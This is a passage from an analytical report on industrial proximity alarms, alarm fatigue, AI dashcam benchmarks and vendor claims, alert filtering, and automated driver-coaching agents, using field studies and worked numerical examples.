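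The operator gets 160 alerts in the shift. If someone is in the truck's path for four of them, 2.5% of the alerts are real, about the same as for the fatigue camera in the safer fleet. If the pickers' tags also beep and four forklifts drive the same route, each picker would get 640 alerts a shift, more than one a minute.

Five metres is also the wrong distance at most speeds. If the operator takes one second to react and the truck then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1.4 metres to stop from 4 kilometres an hour, 3.5 metres from 8 and 6.1 metres from 12. The alarm therefore sounds needlessly early at walking pace. At 12 kilometres an hour it sounds too late, and the truck would still be doing nearly 8 when it reached a picker at the edge of the zone.

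Now suppose the zone depends on the truck's speed and direction. It covers the stopping distance plus one metre in the direction of travel, with a margin of half a metre on each side of the truck. At 8 kilometres an hour the zone is 4.5 metres long, and pickers who stay at their station are outside it. Someone still enters the truck's path on four passes, and on eight others a picker leans into the margin but does not enter the path.

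| Per shift of 160 passes | Fixed 5-metre zone | Zone based on speed and direction |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts with someone in the truck's path | 4 | 4 |
| Alerts with nobody in its path | 156 | 8 |
| Predictive value | 2.5% | 33% |
| Time lost if every alert stopped the truck for 10 seconds | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |

The narrower zone gives less warning of someone who walks out from the side. A picker at normal walking pace would enter it only about 0.4 seconds before she was in front of the truck. The five-metre alarm would already be sounding, but it would sound even if she had stayed at her station. Software that predicted her movement could warn earlier, but it would also react to people who turn towards the lane and stop. A zone that covers only the path ahead would also miss a person standing beside the tail, which swings out in turns on most forklifts because they steer with their back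 wheels.

A basic radius tag could not produce the results in the second column, because the system has to detect where the picker is as well as how close. A warehouse that already owns such tags might benefit more from a cheaper change, such as moving the picking station two metres further from the lane. That would put the pickers five metres away, at the edge of the fixed zone, and stop nearly all the false alarms.

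### Seventeen days on a building site in Shanghai

The largest field experiment on workers' responses was done on a working construction project. In *A field experiment of workers' responses to proximity warnings*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) tracked 72 workers over 17 workdays with a system that warned them when they approached a hazardous area. The system issued 5,391 warnings, about 75 per worker. If everyone worked all 17 days, each worker received an average of four or five warnings a day, far fewer than the pickers in the forklift example would get.

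The hazards were static. For each warning, the researchers recorded the worker's distance from the hazard, then when the worker came closest to it and how close. They used the time between those two points and how much closer the worker got to judge whether the worker had responded, with thresholds of two seconds and two metres.

Luo and colleagues found that workers responded actively to the warnings, and more often in areas rated as high risk. The effect of the risk rating is encouraging because it suggests that workers were using their own judgement about the place as well as reacting to the sound. Carpenters took longer to respond than ironworkers, possibly because they had to work in the areas that triggered warnings, in which case many of the warnings would have been nuisance alerts.

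The response rate alone does not show how much the alarm changed workers' behaviour, because it includes workers who were about to turn round anyway. The two-second threshold is also too long for moving machines. A forklift at 8 kilometres an hour covers 4.4 metres in two seconds, so a response that is quick enough for an open shaft could come after the truck has hit the worker.

Response rates may still be useful to a site manager. The related paper *Hierarchical Bayesian model of worker response to proximity warnings* (2017) treats the estimated rate for each hazard as an indicator of both how well the safety measure works and whether the hazard is valid. If nearly everyone ignores the warning at one stairwell, the manager may need to redraw the zone before retraining the workers.

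### Alarms on a virtual road

Road works are a hard test for proximity alarms because machines reverse near people on foot all day. *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment* (Kim, Anderson and Ahn, 2021) cites 609 worker deaths in American road work zones between 2011 and 2015, and reports that vehicles and mobile equipment running or backing over workers account for more than half of deaths in such zones. In many cases the machine was moving slowly and its alarm was working. A loud, accurate alarm can therefore fail to prevent a death, although fatality records cannot show how often alarms save people.

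The team built a virtual-reality road site to study how this happens. Participants wore a headset and swept debris with a real broom. A street sweeper drove up behind them, sounding its alarm, and then backed away. Eye-tracking sensors recorded whether they looked round. The researchers had told everyone to pay attention to the alarms. If a participant ignored the sweeper too often, it ran them over in the simulation.

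The first experiment had 32 students, half of whom had worked on a construction site. They took longer to look round as the 20-minute session went on, and a vehicle hit 24 of them. A second experiment, reported in *Road Construction Workers' Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness* (Kim, Yan and colleagues, 2022), tested 33 road workers, all with formal safety training. The sweeper always turned back 7.5 metres from a worker until that worker had ignored at least four of the last five alarms, and then it hit them. It hit 21 of the 33 workers.

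The researchers interpret the decline as habituation, but it could also be the cry-wolf effect. Every alarm correctly signalled an approaching sweeper, but none of the early alarms was followed by a collision, and participants noticed this. Those whom the sweeper hit said they had concluded that it was moving in a cycle and would not hurt them. That was a sensible inference after ten or more harmless approaches, and workers on real sites experience thousands. An experiment in which the sweeper came dangerously close on some approaches would help to separate the two explanations.

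A simulator study of machine operators comes closer to isolating habituation. In *Measuring Habituation to Auditory Warnings Using Behavioral and Physiological Data* (2024), participants had to press the brake whenever they heard a warning, so they had no reason to decide that some alarms could be ignored. Their reactions still slowed as the warnings repeated, though tiredness or boredom during the session could account for part of the slowing.

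The road-worker experiment was mainly about boredom. Workers who scored higher on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored checked the sweeper less often, and each extra point multiplied the odds of a virtual accident by 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.79). Kim and colleagues suggest tailoring safety training to personality. The questionnaire would be of little help to an employer choosing who works near machines. The statistical model classified 24 of the 33 workers correctly (73%), and predicting an accident for every worker would have been right for 21.

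### Whether a virtual accident restores attention

The participants in the student experiment returned a week later. Those hit by a vehicle in the first session now looked round on 70% of approaches, up from 38%. The rate among the other eight rose from 71% to 78%, but this change was not statistically significant.

Part of the first group's larger rise may be regression to the mean, because the group consisted of people who had checked too rarely in their first session. They had also learned that the simulated vehicles could hit them. No one who had checked as rarely but avoided an accident returned for a second session, so Kim and colleagues could not measure how much the accident itself contributed.

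The accident counts show a less clear pattern than the checking rates. In the second session, vehicles hit 10 of the 24 students who had already had an accident and six of the eight who had not. Those eight checked the sweeper often, but the simulation also sent a truck into the lane after about 15 minutes, regardless of what the participant had been doing, so checking one machine often may not be enough to avoid another.

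In *Virtual accident curb risk habituation in workers by restoring sensory responses* (2023), Kim, Grégoire and colleagues repeated the test with 31 construction workers. A virtual vehicle hit 20 of them in the first session, and a week later those 20 workers' checking rate was about 62 percentage points higher. The similar numbers and shared task suggest that some of the road workers may have taken part in both studies, so the studies should not count as two independent confirmations.

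This study also recorded brain activity in 19 workers as they listened to an alarm and a matched control sound. Before the training, their brains responded less to the alarm than to the control sound about half a second after it began. After the training, the difference was no longer significant. This suggests that the training changed more than the workers' conscious strategy for the game. But 16 of the 19 had experienced the accident, leaving only three for comparison, and repeating the session might have had some effect by itself.

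According to *Immersive Tech on the Alert*, an article from the American engineering society ASME, the team has since taken trained workers back to live highway sites, where they spent more time watching approaching vehicles. The follow-up lasted one to two weeks. Namgyun Kim, who led the work, told ASME that longer studies were needed and that the time needed to train a large workforce was a bigger obstacle than the cost of headsets.

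### Different sounds and fewer alarms

Another approach is to change the alarm sound. *Effectiveness of alarm sounds in preventing operator habituation to auditory warnings* (2024) compared four sounds in a driving simulation with 21 participants: a conventional tone, a sound resembling a dangerous situation, the participant's own name, and the name combined with the danger sound. The researchers used reaction time and skin conductance as signs of habituation, and recommended using the participant's name as the alarm.

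This is plausible, because people tend to notice their own name in noise. It is also easy to try if operators who share a forklift log in at the start of a shift. But a simulator session is too short to tell how long the advantage would last, and a new sound doesn't reduce the number of false alarms.

Suppressing unnecessary alarms deals with that problem more directly. *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings* proposes a system that takes account of the worker's field of view, because a warning about an excavator is probably redundant if the worker is already facing it. The paper tests the system using a virtual mannequin with a cone-shaped sensor on its head.

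Participants in the virtual-road experiments stopped worrying about the sweeper because they had watched it and decided it was harmless. A system that assumed workers who looked at a machine were aware of the danger could stay silent for workers who had made the same judgment. It might be safer to use a worker's gaze to delay or soften the alarm, and to sound it at full strength if the machine kept coming.

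### Machines that slow or stop by themselves

Automatic braking does not have to wait the second that an operator needs to react. If the brake in the forklift example engaged after 0.2 seconds, the truck would stop from 8 kilometres an hour in 1.7 metres instead of 3.5. However, OSHA tells drivers to brake smoothly, and a hard automatic stop could throw a load off the forks. False alarms also cause more delay because they stop the truck. With the fixed five-metre zone, the truck would lose almost half an hour a shift at one picking station.

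Underground coal mines have more experience with this trade-off than warehouses do. American rules require proximity detection on most continuous mining machines, which cut coal while an operator on foot steers them by remote control. Bissert, Carr and DuCarme explain in *Proximity Detection Zones* (2016) that limited space and visibility may put the operator close to the machine. In 2015, the mine safety regulator also proposed requiring the systems on coal haulers and scoops. It had not enacted that rule by 2019, but some mines had installed the equipment voluntarily. The equipment slows the vehicle when a tagged worker enters the outer zone and stops it when the worker enters the inner zone.

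*Mineworkers' Perceptions of Mobile Proximity Detection Systems* (Bellanca, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) analysed interviews with 217 workers at seven mines that had tried these systems. More than 80% said the systems made work in the area harder, and nearly 70% were concerned about how and when the system took control. The three questions in the analysis asked what workers disliked, how the system could endanger them and what they would change, so the percentages are better evidence of which problems exist than of the overall balance of opinion.

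The miners reported unnecessary stops from once a day to as many as 15 times during a single cut of coal. The stops were abrupt and jolted the drivers. To stay out of one machine's detection zone, workers stood closer to other machines that had no detection, or to freshly cut walls that could shed rock. Several miners described an operator on foot who backed towards a coal hauler and triggered its proximity system. The hauler then could not move out of the way, and the operator walked into it.

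Swanson and Bellanca (2019), in *If the Technology Fits*, asked nine managers and other leaders at two mines about the same kind of equipment. Only two agreed that it kept workers safe, although most thought it was easy to use. They did see benefits, including that workers had learned to stay further from the machines. Newer haulers at one mine also slowed in stages and set the brake only when barely moving, which removed the jolt. Elsewhere, slowing left some loaded haulers without enough power to pull away, and drivers at one mine resorted to tow straps.

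Getting to that point took a lot of work. One of the mines had expected to need ten zones and ended up with 40. It gave workers 10 to 20 hours of hands-on training, assigned one employee to the project half-time, and paid a technician to clean and charge the tags every day. Other operators had suspended use on mobile equipment because the technology was hard to fit into daily work, according to a government filing, *Request for Office of Management and Budget Review and Approval*. Bellanca also reported in *Mobile PDS User Feedback* that use had declined since 2015.

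The expected benefit is also uncertain. The regulator estimated that the systems could prevent about 15 deaths and 70 injuries in ten years. Bellanca and colleagues report 42 fatal and 179 non-fatal accidents of the relevant kind in underground coal haulage from 1984 to 2014, an average of about 14 fatal and 58 non-fatal accidents per decade. Unless the regulator included other kinds of machine or accident, it assumed that the systems would prevent more harm than occurred in an average decade.

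### Overrides and missing tags

Operators can ignore false warnings one at a time, but to avoid false stops they have to switch the protection off, and it then stays off when a real danger comes. In June 2017, a continuous mining machine killed its operator by pinning him against a wall of coal. Someone had engaged the emergency override, so the proximity system neither warned him nor stopped the machine, according to MSHA, the US mine safety regulator. Swanson and Bellanca add that operators at the mine commonly used the override during production, and that the equipment had logged 87 earlier activations of this operator's override.

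MSHA advises using the override only to move the machine to a safe place for repairs, but this advice doesn't cover who should have access to the override. One mine manager told Swanson and Bellanca that he liked to limit workers' access to the controls. Locking the override completely could leave operators without it in an emergency. Miners worried that after a roof fall, a colleague on foot could trigger the system and trap a driver who was trying to get out.

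A reasonable compromise would let the operator override the stop for a minute or two at crawling speed, with the audible warning still on, and notify a supervisor the same day. The supervisor's role matters most, because the log of eighty-seven overrides was available before anyone died and was a clear sign that the zone was wrong, the equipment was faulty or production pressure was too high.

Tag systems can also fail without anyone choosing to disable them. After another death, in 2016, MSHA found that the mine had not provided a secure way to attach the tag to the operator. At one of the mines Swanson and Bellanca visited, workers had no room on their belts, so they hung their tags from improvised hooks, and the tags sometimes fell off. Some workers also took off their belts for heavy work and forgot to put them back on. The machine operator gets no alert for a person without a tag, and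 may assume that nobody is there. In a warehouse, this could easily happen with visiting lorry drivers or first-day agency staff who have no tag.

False alarms affected the miners' attention as well as their equipment. Personal dust monitors, radios and cables interfered with the tags, and at one mine the resulting beeps lasted the whole shift. "You're going to tune it out," one leader said. Automatic stopping did not prevent the cry-wolf effect at these mines, because the same unreliable signal controlled both the alarm and the brakes.

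### Months of exposure and the gap in warehouses

The virtual-road sessions lasted 20 minutes and the Shanghai experiment 17 days, so neither can show what happens after six months. Responses might keep falling, or recover after each weekend or change of layout. Over time, tags lose charge, new subcontractors arrive, and a supervisor under pressure may turn the volume down. People in a simulator could also be careless because they can't get hurt, but they could be more careful because they know researchers are tracking their eyes, and it is hard to say which influence is stronger.

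Kim's team has some indirect evidence on longer exposure to alarms. In the work described by ASME, experienced construction workers registered alarms at a basic sensory level but gave them less attention than people with no construction experience did. Years of hearing alarms are a likely cause, but the groups could also differ in other ways, including hearing damage from years of noise.

There is even less evidence from warehouses. *Visual collision warning displays in industrial trucks* compared four warning lights by how quickly drivers braked and how much effort the task took. The results are useful for designing a cab but do not cover repeated exposure at work. Other forklift tests have mostly checked whether the equipment detects a person. There seems to be no warehouse study like the Shanghai experiment, which logged warnings for weeks and measured the response to each.

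Findings from construction sites may not transfer well to warehouses. A forklift passes the same pickers far more often than an excavator passes the same labourer, so alarms could lose their effect sooner. But a warehouse layout is stable enough for managers to adjust the alarm zones, or to put up a barrier and need fewer alarms.

A warehouse operator could fill much of the gap with equipment it already has. For the first month, the system would silently record every entry into the zone. The company would then switch on the alarm in a random half of its forklifts and, for six months, log every override and the time from each alert to the first touch of the brake. The silent month is essential because good operators already slow down at a picking station, and without it the company would attribute that slowing to the alarm.

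## Accuracy tests and operating records of commercial systems

Companies choosing an AI camera today have little evidence like the field trials. They mostly have test-track comparisons, accuracy figures and customers' results, nearly all of which vendors paid for or published. Buyers can still learn from this material, especially about how much of what a camera detects reaches a supervisor.

### The Virginia Tech comparison

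*AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test, which compared cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx mounted side by side on one windscreen. One driver staged six unsafe behaviours in a heavy truck on Virginia Tech's closed road. Motive paid for the study and chose the behaviours. The driver repeated each one about 39 times: 15 by day, 15 at night and nine at twilight. The researchers rotated the cameras through three positions on the windscreen because position can affect what a camera detects.

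They recorded whether each camera alerted the driver and whether the event reached the vendor's online dashboard, where a supervisor would see it. The dashboard figures below are the trials with any alert minus those with only an in-cab alert.

| Share of trials | Motive, in cab | Motive, dashboard | Samsara, in cab | Samsara, dashboard | Lytx, in cab | Lytx, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
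| Phone call | 95% | 95% | 38% | 18% | 28% | 5% |
| Texting, phone held up | 92% | 89% | 47% | 16% | 18% | 3% |
| Texting, phone in lap | 53% | 53% | 15% | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| Following too closely | 67% | 100% | 18% | 18% | 28% | 13% |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | off | off |
| No seat belt | 100% | 18% | not enabled | not enabled | 100% | 18% |

Motive's camera raised the most alerts for every behaviour except the missing seat belt, where it tied with Lytx. But the alerts drivers received did not always match the events on supervisors' dashboards. Motive and Lytx both warned the driver about the seat belt in every trial, yet only about one trial in five reached either dashboard. Motive stores at most two seat-belt events per vehicle per day, which might explain why so few of its trials appeared. For close following, a third of Motive's events reached the dashboard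 without any warning in the cab, so a driver could first hear about them from a supervisor.

Detection rates also fell in low light. Lytx's camera detected 73% of phone calls by day and none at night or twilight. Motive's detected 67% of lap texting by day and 40% at night. The overall averages are therefore a poor guide for a company that drives mostly at night. The tests were also limited to dry weather and one driver, a white man with glasses who wore a white shirt to make the dark seat belt stand out.

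Some results depended on how the staged behaviour compared with each vendor's alert threshold. The driver followed a car at a gap of about one second for 30 seconds. Motive's threshold was a one-second gap held for ten seconds, and Samsara's was the same gap held for 15, so small variations in the driver's following distance could determine whether either camera raised an alert. Samsara's few alerts came after 26 seconds on average, so a longer trial might have produced more. Lytx's threshold was the easiest to meet, a 1.5-second gap held for four seconds, but its camera raised an alert in only 28% of trials.

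### How Motive used the results

According to Fleet Maintenance's *All AI dashcams the true winner in technology comparison study* (2023), Motive advertised that its camera had succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 32% for Lytx and 21% for Samsara. These figures match the share of trials that produced an alert, either in the cab or on the dashboard, when the six behaviours tested are given equal weight.

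That average includes zeros for Lytx's stop-sign alert, which Lytx had switched off for all its customers because of false alarms, and for Samsara's seat-belt alert, which the researchers later learned was not properly enabled. Without those two behaviours, the averages are 85% for Motive, 32% for Samsara and 23% for Lytx. Motive is still well ahead, but its average is about 2.6 times Samsara's instead of four times. Leaving out the stop-sign test also makes Samsara look better, because its camera missed all 39 rolling stops.

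In February 2026, an arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million and a permanent injunction over Motive's marketing claims, according to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive's marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026). The case also covered allegations that Motive had accessed Samsara's platform without permission. FleetOwner's *Both Motive and Samsara share wins and losses in ongoing legal battle* (2026) reports that Motive must now state on its website that its claims of being three to four times more successful, accurate and speedy than Samsara were "literally false". Motive has stopped using two studies it had commissioned, one of them a 2022 test by the research firm Strategy Analytics.

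The corrective statement concerns Motive's advertising, not how Virginia Tech recorded the trials. Samsara had complained that safety features were disabled on its test units, but the decision is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the complaint influenced it. The 2022 test is another reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a camera. According to Motive's announcement at the time, Lytx's camera detected 61% of unsafe behaviour in that test, nearly twice its figure a year later.

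### Detection without false alarms

Lytx objected that the Virginia Tech study left out precision, the vendors' usual term for predictive value. Jim Brady, Lytx's vice-president of product management, told Fleet Maintenance that a camera could capture more events by being "significantly noisier". Virginia Tech replied that it had seen no false alerts during the test but had not designed the study to measure them.

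Brady was right, though he had a commercial reason to say this. Suppose drivers in a fleet of 500 vehicles use their phones 400 times a day, and the company can choose between two hypothetical cameras.

| Per day | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use detected | 380 (95%) | 160 (40%) |
| False alarms | 1,620 | 40 |
| All alerts | 2,000 | 200 |
| Predictive value | 19% | 80% |
| Review time at 45 seconds a clip | 25 hours | 2.5 hours |

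Camera A produces four alerts per vehicle per day, and reviewing them would take more than three people working full-time. A test consisting only of staged phone use would show that A detects more than B but would not measure the extra review time. Some companies would still think A worthwhile, because it finds 220 more real cases than B for 22.5 more hours of work, or about six minutes per extra case.

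A lack of false alarms on a test track is weak evidence that a camera rarely produces them. If the trials had included ten hours of ordinary driving with no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 an hour, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 500 vehicles driving eight hours a day would produce 1,200 false alarms a day, which would take 15 hours to review.

Lytx's own figure has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't count the events the camera misses. Brady said its customers get 95% precision or better on real roads, based on tens of thousands of events a week. A camera can reach that figure by flagging only the most obvious cases, and the Virginia Tech results suggest that Lytx's camera did miss many of the less obvious ones. A buyer needs both the precision and the share of events detected, measured on the same vehicles over the same period.

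### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Virginia Tech has since tested a camera from Nauto, another American vendor. *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025) covers six behaviours in a heavy truck and five manoeuvres in a lighter vehicle, all of which the sponsor selected. According to Fleet Maintenance's *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study*, Nauto sponsored the test, which copied the 2023 protocol.

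Work Truck's *Nauto Demonstrates Strong Performance in Distracted Driving Detection and Alert Timing* (2025) reports that Nauto's camera detected every staged use of a phone and alerted the driver in under five seconds on average. The article calls the alerts up to four times faster than those in the 2023 study, but this compares Nauto's camera in late 2024 with its rivals' products from about a year and a half earlier. The article also refers to real-world driving, whereas Nauto's own release describes a test track. Work Truck's *VTTI Study* covers a second set of results, in which Nauto reported success rates of "up to" 90% when a distracted driver approached an obstacle. This figure is for the best scenario, not the average.

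Independent work has concentrated on private cars. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, published an updated *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) that includes warning tests, an on-road evaluation and accessories that obscure part of the driver. The procedure does not cover fleet dashcams, but fleet buyers could also test with such accessories, since sunglasses and caps are common in trucks. Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 car owners for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. Among those who used the system, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 37% a drowsiness alert. Some of the alerts seemed false to them, but a survey cannot establish whether they were.

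There seems to be no independent test of fleet cameras from these two years that gives both detection rates and false alarms. A large company could run its own. Motive's chief executive, Shoaib Makani, told employees that customers choose Motive after trying it in their own vehicles for months. Such trials are a sensible way to compare cameras, as long as the customer also checks what the cameras missed. A customer could fit two cameras in each of 20 trucks, record continuously, and have someone watch a random sample of hours without knowing which camera flagged what. The sample would need to be large to include rare behaviours such as microsleeps, but phone use and missing seat belts should turn up quickly.

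### What the filters throw away

Few companies can spare 25 staff hours a day to watch clips, so vendors and employers filter out most alerts before a supervisor sees them. Every filtering method also removes some alerts about real dangers.

Thresholds filter out some events before the system records a clip. A driver who texts in bursts just short of the minimum duration for recording leaves no record, so nobody can check later whether that minimum was too long.

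Vendor staff can reject a real event because the clip is ambiguous or too short. A driver whose head drops may look as if he is checking his mirror or reading a delivery note, and a reviewer who sees only those few seconds doesn't know that he has been yawning for an hour. According to Work Truck's *Lytx Fatigue Detection Technology Surges in Fleet Adoption, Achieves 90% Accuracy* (2025), Lytx claims 90% accuracy for its combination of AI and human review of fatigue, and says that rival products typically fall below 50%. Lytx doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. If accuracy means the share of confirmed alerts that are real, it leaves out the real events that reviewers rejected. Human review also moves the work of checking alerts to the vendor's staff without reducing it, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry them.

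A second AI model can do the same job more cheaply. Dashcam computers are not powerful enough to run the most accurate models, so LightMetrics, which supplies video software to fleets, sends each flagged clip to a larger model in the cloud. Automotive Fleet's *LightMetrics Launches Cloud AI Layer to Reduce False Driver Safety Alerts* reports that this raised the share of drowsiness alerts that were correct from 94% to 99.1% in early use.

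The announcement gives no figure for real alerts that the model discarded, and the improvement could have occurred whether it discarded none or many. At 94%, 940 of every 1,000 alerts are real and 60 are false. If the second model removed 51 false alerts and no real ones, 940 of the remaining 949 would be real, which is 99.1%. If it removed 53 false alerts and 140 real alerts about drowsy drivers, 800 of the remaining 807 would be real, which is also 99.1%.

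The two models may also have the same weaknesses. If the developers trained both with few night-time clips of drivers in glasses, the second will tend to reject the doubtful cases that the first only just caught. Those errors would repeatedly affect the same drivers. A model that receives only flagged clips also cannot recover anything the camera missed.

Ranking clips by severity deletes none of them, but a supervisor who stops after the first page never sees the rest. Such a supervisor is most likely to miss a pattern of mild signs. If a driver rubs his face at five every morning, the pattern suggests that his shift starts too early, but his clips may never rank high enough to reach the first page.

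The table applies each method separately to camera A's 2,000 daily alerts, of which 380 are real. The error rates are invented.

| Filter | Clips left | Review time | Real events lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 25 hours | 0 |
| Threshold that removes half the false alarms and a fifth of real events | 1,114 | 14 hours | 76 |
| Cloud model that removes 90% of false alarms and 5% of real events | 523 | 6.5 hours | 19 |
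| Watching only the 200 highest-ranked clips, all of them real | 200 | 2.5 hours | 180 |

On these assumptions the cloud model is the best compromise, but the company would have to know the 5% figure to be sure. It could estimate the figure by watching 50 randomly chosen rejected clips each working day, which would take about 38 minutes. After 20 days it would have watched 1,000 clips, including about 13 real events, which is enough to notice if most of the events came from the same few drivers. This requires the vendor to keep rejected clips and let the customer open them, so a buyer should write both conditions into the contract.

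### Correcting a score for context

A driver's risk score can be unfair even when the events behind it are recorded correctly. Two drivers may brake hard equally often, one because she looks at her phone and the other because his employer gave him too many deliveries in heavy rain. In *Contextual Intelligent Decisions*, Mafeni Mase, Pekaslan and colleagues (2022) proposed adjusting risk scores for such circumstances using the opinions of people who know the industry. Microlise, a British telematics company, part-funded the work, and one of the researchers worked there.

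The team revised factors from earlier research in five workshops with nine specialists, producing a final list of 31 factors. It then surveyed 93 people in the UK: 20 drivers, 24 fleet managers, 23 researchers and 26 road safety professionals. They rated how each factor affects a lorry driver's performance from 1 (strong negative impact) to 9 (strong positive impact), with 5 meaning no impact. They could give a range instead of a single number if they were unsure.

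The researchers combined the answers using fuzzy sets, a mathematical way of representing vague categories and disagreement, and reduced each factor to one number. High time pressure came out at 2.45, low time pressure at 7.55 and rain at 3.78. The adjustment averages the numbers for the circumstances of a trip and turns the result into a multiplier:

multiplier = 0.5 + (average − 1) / 8

An average of 5 gives a multiplier of 1, which leaves the score unchanged. In the paper's example, two drivers in rain each have a risk score of 83.09 out of 100, where higher is worse. The driver under high time pressure has an average of about 3.1 and a multiplier of 0.764, so his score drops to 63.48. The driver under low time pressure has a multiplier of 1.084, so her score rises to 90.06.

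This is a reasonable way to judge how much blame each driver deserves, but a poor way to estimate who is likely to crash. Rain and a tight schedule do not make hard braking safer, and the first driver may well be in more danger than the second. A supervisor who used the corrected scores to decide whom to deal with first would put the first driver further down the list, even though someone ought to change his schedule that day. An employer could avoid this by keeping both scores, using the original to find danger and the corrected one for bonuses and discipline.

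The method also has practical problems. The multiplier can reach 1.5, so any score above about 67 could end up over 100. The employer usually records how much time pressure there was, and has an interest in understating it. Fleet managers disagreed with the other three groups about most factors. Their agreement with drivers, for example, was below 0.5 for 27 of the 31 factors, on a scale where 1 is total agreement. The method combines the four groups' views by giving them equal weight, but nobody has checked the corrected scores against crashes.

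The experts in this proposal also never review individual trips. They set the weights once, and the software applies them to every driver. A supervisor who watches the clip and sees a child run into the road can make a correction that no list of 31 factors would include.

### AI agents that coach drivers

Several vendors now sell software that does part of the supervisor's job. In June 2026, Netradyne launched a set of AI agents for coaching, incident response, reporting and driver recognition, according to FleetOwner's *Netradyne unveils AI platform to improve fleet safety and operations* (2026). The company's cameras already identified risks and chose an intervention. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response* that the new platform also starts and carries out the follow-up. One agent sends drivers the company's "DriverStars" for good driving,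 and another prepares performance figures and commentary for senior managers.

Motive made similar changes a month earlier. Work Truck reported in May 2026 that the company had automated rewards and extended its AI Coach to give drivers personal feedback on safety, fuel use and compliance. Samsara's AI voice agent phones drivers after an alert, a task dispatchers used to do.

It is unclear which of Netradyne's steps require a manager's approval. An incident-response agent might prepare a report for a manager to sign or send messages by itself, which are very different forms of oversight. At Motive, only an administrator can dismiss a driver's event, and each company decides what score earns the full bonus. Neither rule requires anyone to check a coaching message before the driver gets it.

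There is a good case for automating these messages, because a supervisor with 2,000 alerts a day will not coach most drivers, and coaching seems to work better within a week of the event. But the trials that support coaching tested conversations with a supervisor who had power over the driver's job, so a message from software may not have the same effect.

Software can also write convincing advice about something it has misunderstood. *Multi-Frame Vision-Language Model for Long-form Reasoning in Driver Behavior Analysis* (Takato, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2024) describes an early prototype that analysed road and driver footage together and wrote coaching notes. Training raised its share of correct answers to questions about events in 100 test videos from 43.4% to 67.7%. Today's models are far more capable, so the error rate is a poor guide to products now on sale. One sample note shows a problem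 that better recognition would not solve. The software correctly found that a driver had braked hard because an animal crossed the road, and classed the event as unpreventable. It then advised staying focused and reacting calmly, which the driver had apparently just done.

Requiring human approval is not enough to catch such mistakes. If an agent drafts 200 coaching messages a day and a supervisor spends ten seconds approving each, the approvals take 33 minutes. Watching the video clips they are based on would take two and a half hours. A supervisor with only 33 minutes can check the wording of the messages but can't verify that the events happened.

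A company could instead decide which actions need human review by how much harm a mistake would do. Reminders and praise can go out automatically, provided the driver can easily reply that the software was wrong. A named person should watch the clip before anything goes on a driver's record, affects pay or goes to an insurer. The software could immediately order a tired driver to stop, because waiting for approval is dangerous, and a person could decide when the driver restarts. Even automatic praise needs some checking, because a driver who has covered the camera may have a perfect record.

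### Fixed cameras in warehouses

In a warehouse, software can also check video from wall and ceiling cameras for people walking in forklift lanes, forklifts that do not slow at a junction, or blocked exits. Some systems can sound an alarm immediately, but much of their value comes from showing a supervisor where near misses happen. In the earlier example of repeated events at the end of one aisle, a fixed camera would also show what the pedestrians were doing and which way they came from.

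If a warehouse keeps the full recording from a fixed camera, a safety manager can measure what the software missed, which is an advantage over a system that stores only short clips. She could watch ten randomly chosen hours from one crossing and count the near misses. If she found 12 and the software had flagged nine of them, its detection rate at that crossing would be about 75%. The rate could be much lower at a crossing where racking blocks the view.

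There seems to be no controlled study of whether these cameras reduce injuries. A vendor's case study of one warehouse cannot show this, because serious injuries at a single site are too rare to separate an effect from chance. Suppose a warehouse has eight injuries in the year before it installs the software and four in the year after. The vendor could truthfully report a 50% reduction, but if the software had no effect, a drop at least that large would still happen about 19% of the time, given 12 injuries over the two years.

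Case studies can mislead because vendors choose which customers to publicise. If a vendor had 50 warehouse customers, each averaging eight injuries a year, and its software had no effect, injuries would still fall by half or more at about six of the sites from one year to the next by chance. The vendor could then publish six impressive case studies in which every number was correct. A buyer should therefore ask for the combined result from every site that installed the system by a certain date, including those that later cancelled.

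A camera's effect on total injuries also depends on which kinds of injury it can prevent. If forklifts cause one in ten of a warehouse's injuries, a camera that prevented every forklift accident would reduce the total by 10%. A claimed 50% fall in all injuries would need another explanation, such as better lifting equipment, fewer temporary workers or a quieter year.

### Vendors' before-and-after claims

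Claims about vehicle fleets have the same problems with chance and selection, and some additional ones. Work Truck reported in May 2026 that Netradyne had reduced at-fault crashes by 66% across a network of Domino's franchises. Five franchises with more than 1,000 vehicles use the system. That number of vehicles makes chance a less likely explanation, but the result depends on what "at-fault" meant before and after the cameras were installed.

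Cameras change how companies assign blame for crashes. Jeff Mendenhall of Foundation Building Materials, an American supplier, told Fleet Maintenance that before his company had cameras, it would settle claims even when its driver was not at fault. Suppose a fleet has 40 crashes a year and, without video, accepts blame for 30 of them. With video, it can show that its drivers caused only 18. Recorded at-fault crashes fall by 40%, although the total number of crashes is unchanged. This saves the company money and is fairer to the drivers, but it does not make anyone safer. The total number of crashes per million miles would show whether safety had improved.

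Mendenhall also described a much faster result. Samsara's driver-facing cameras detected 800 events among 300 drivers, and alerts fell to zero within three days of the company reminding drivers that they could lose their jobs. The threat probably changed behaviour, but false alarms should have continued even if every driver behaved perfectly. At one false alarm per 100 hours, 300 drivers working eight-hour days would produce 24 a day. Either the system had almost no false alarms, or something else had changed, such as the settings, the way the company counted alerts or how many cameras were covered.

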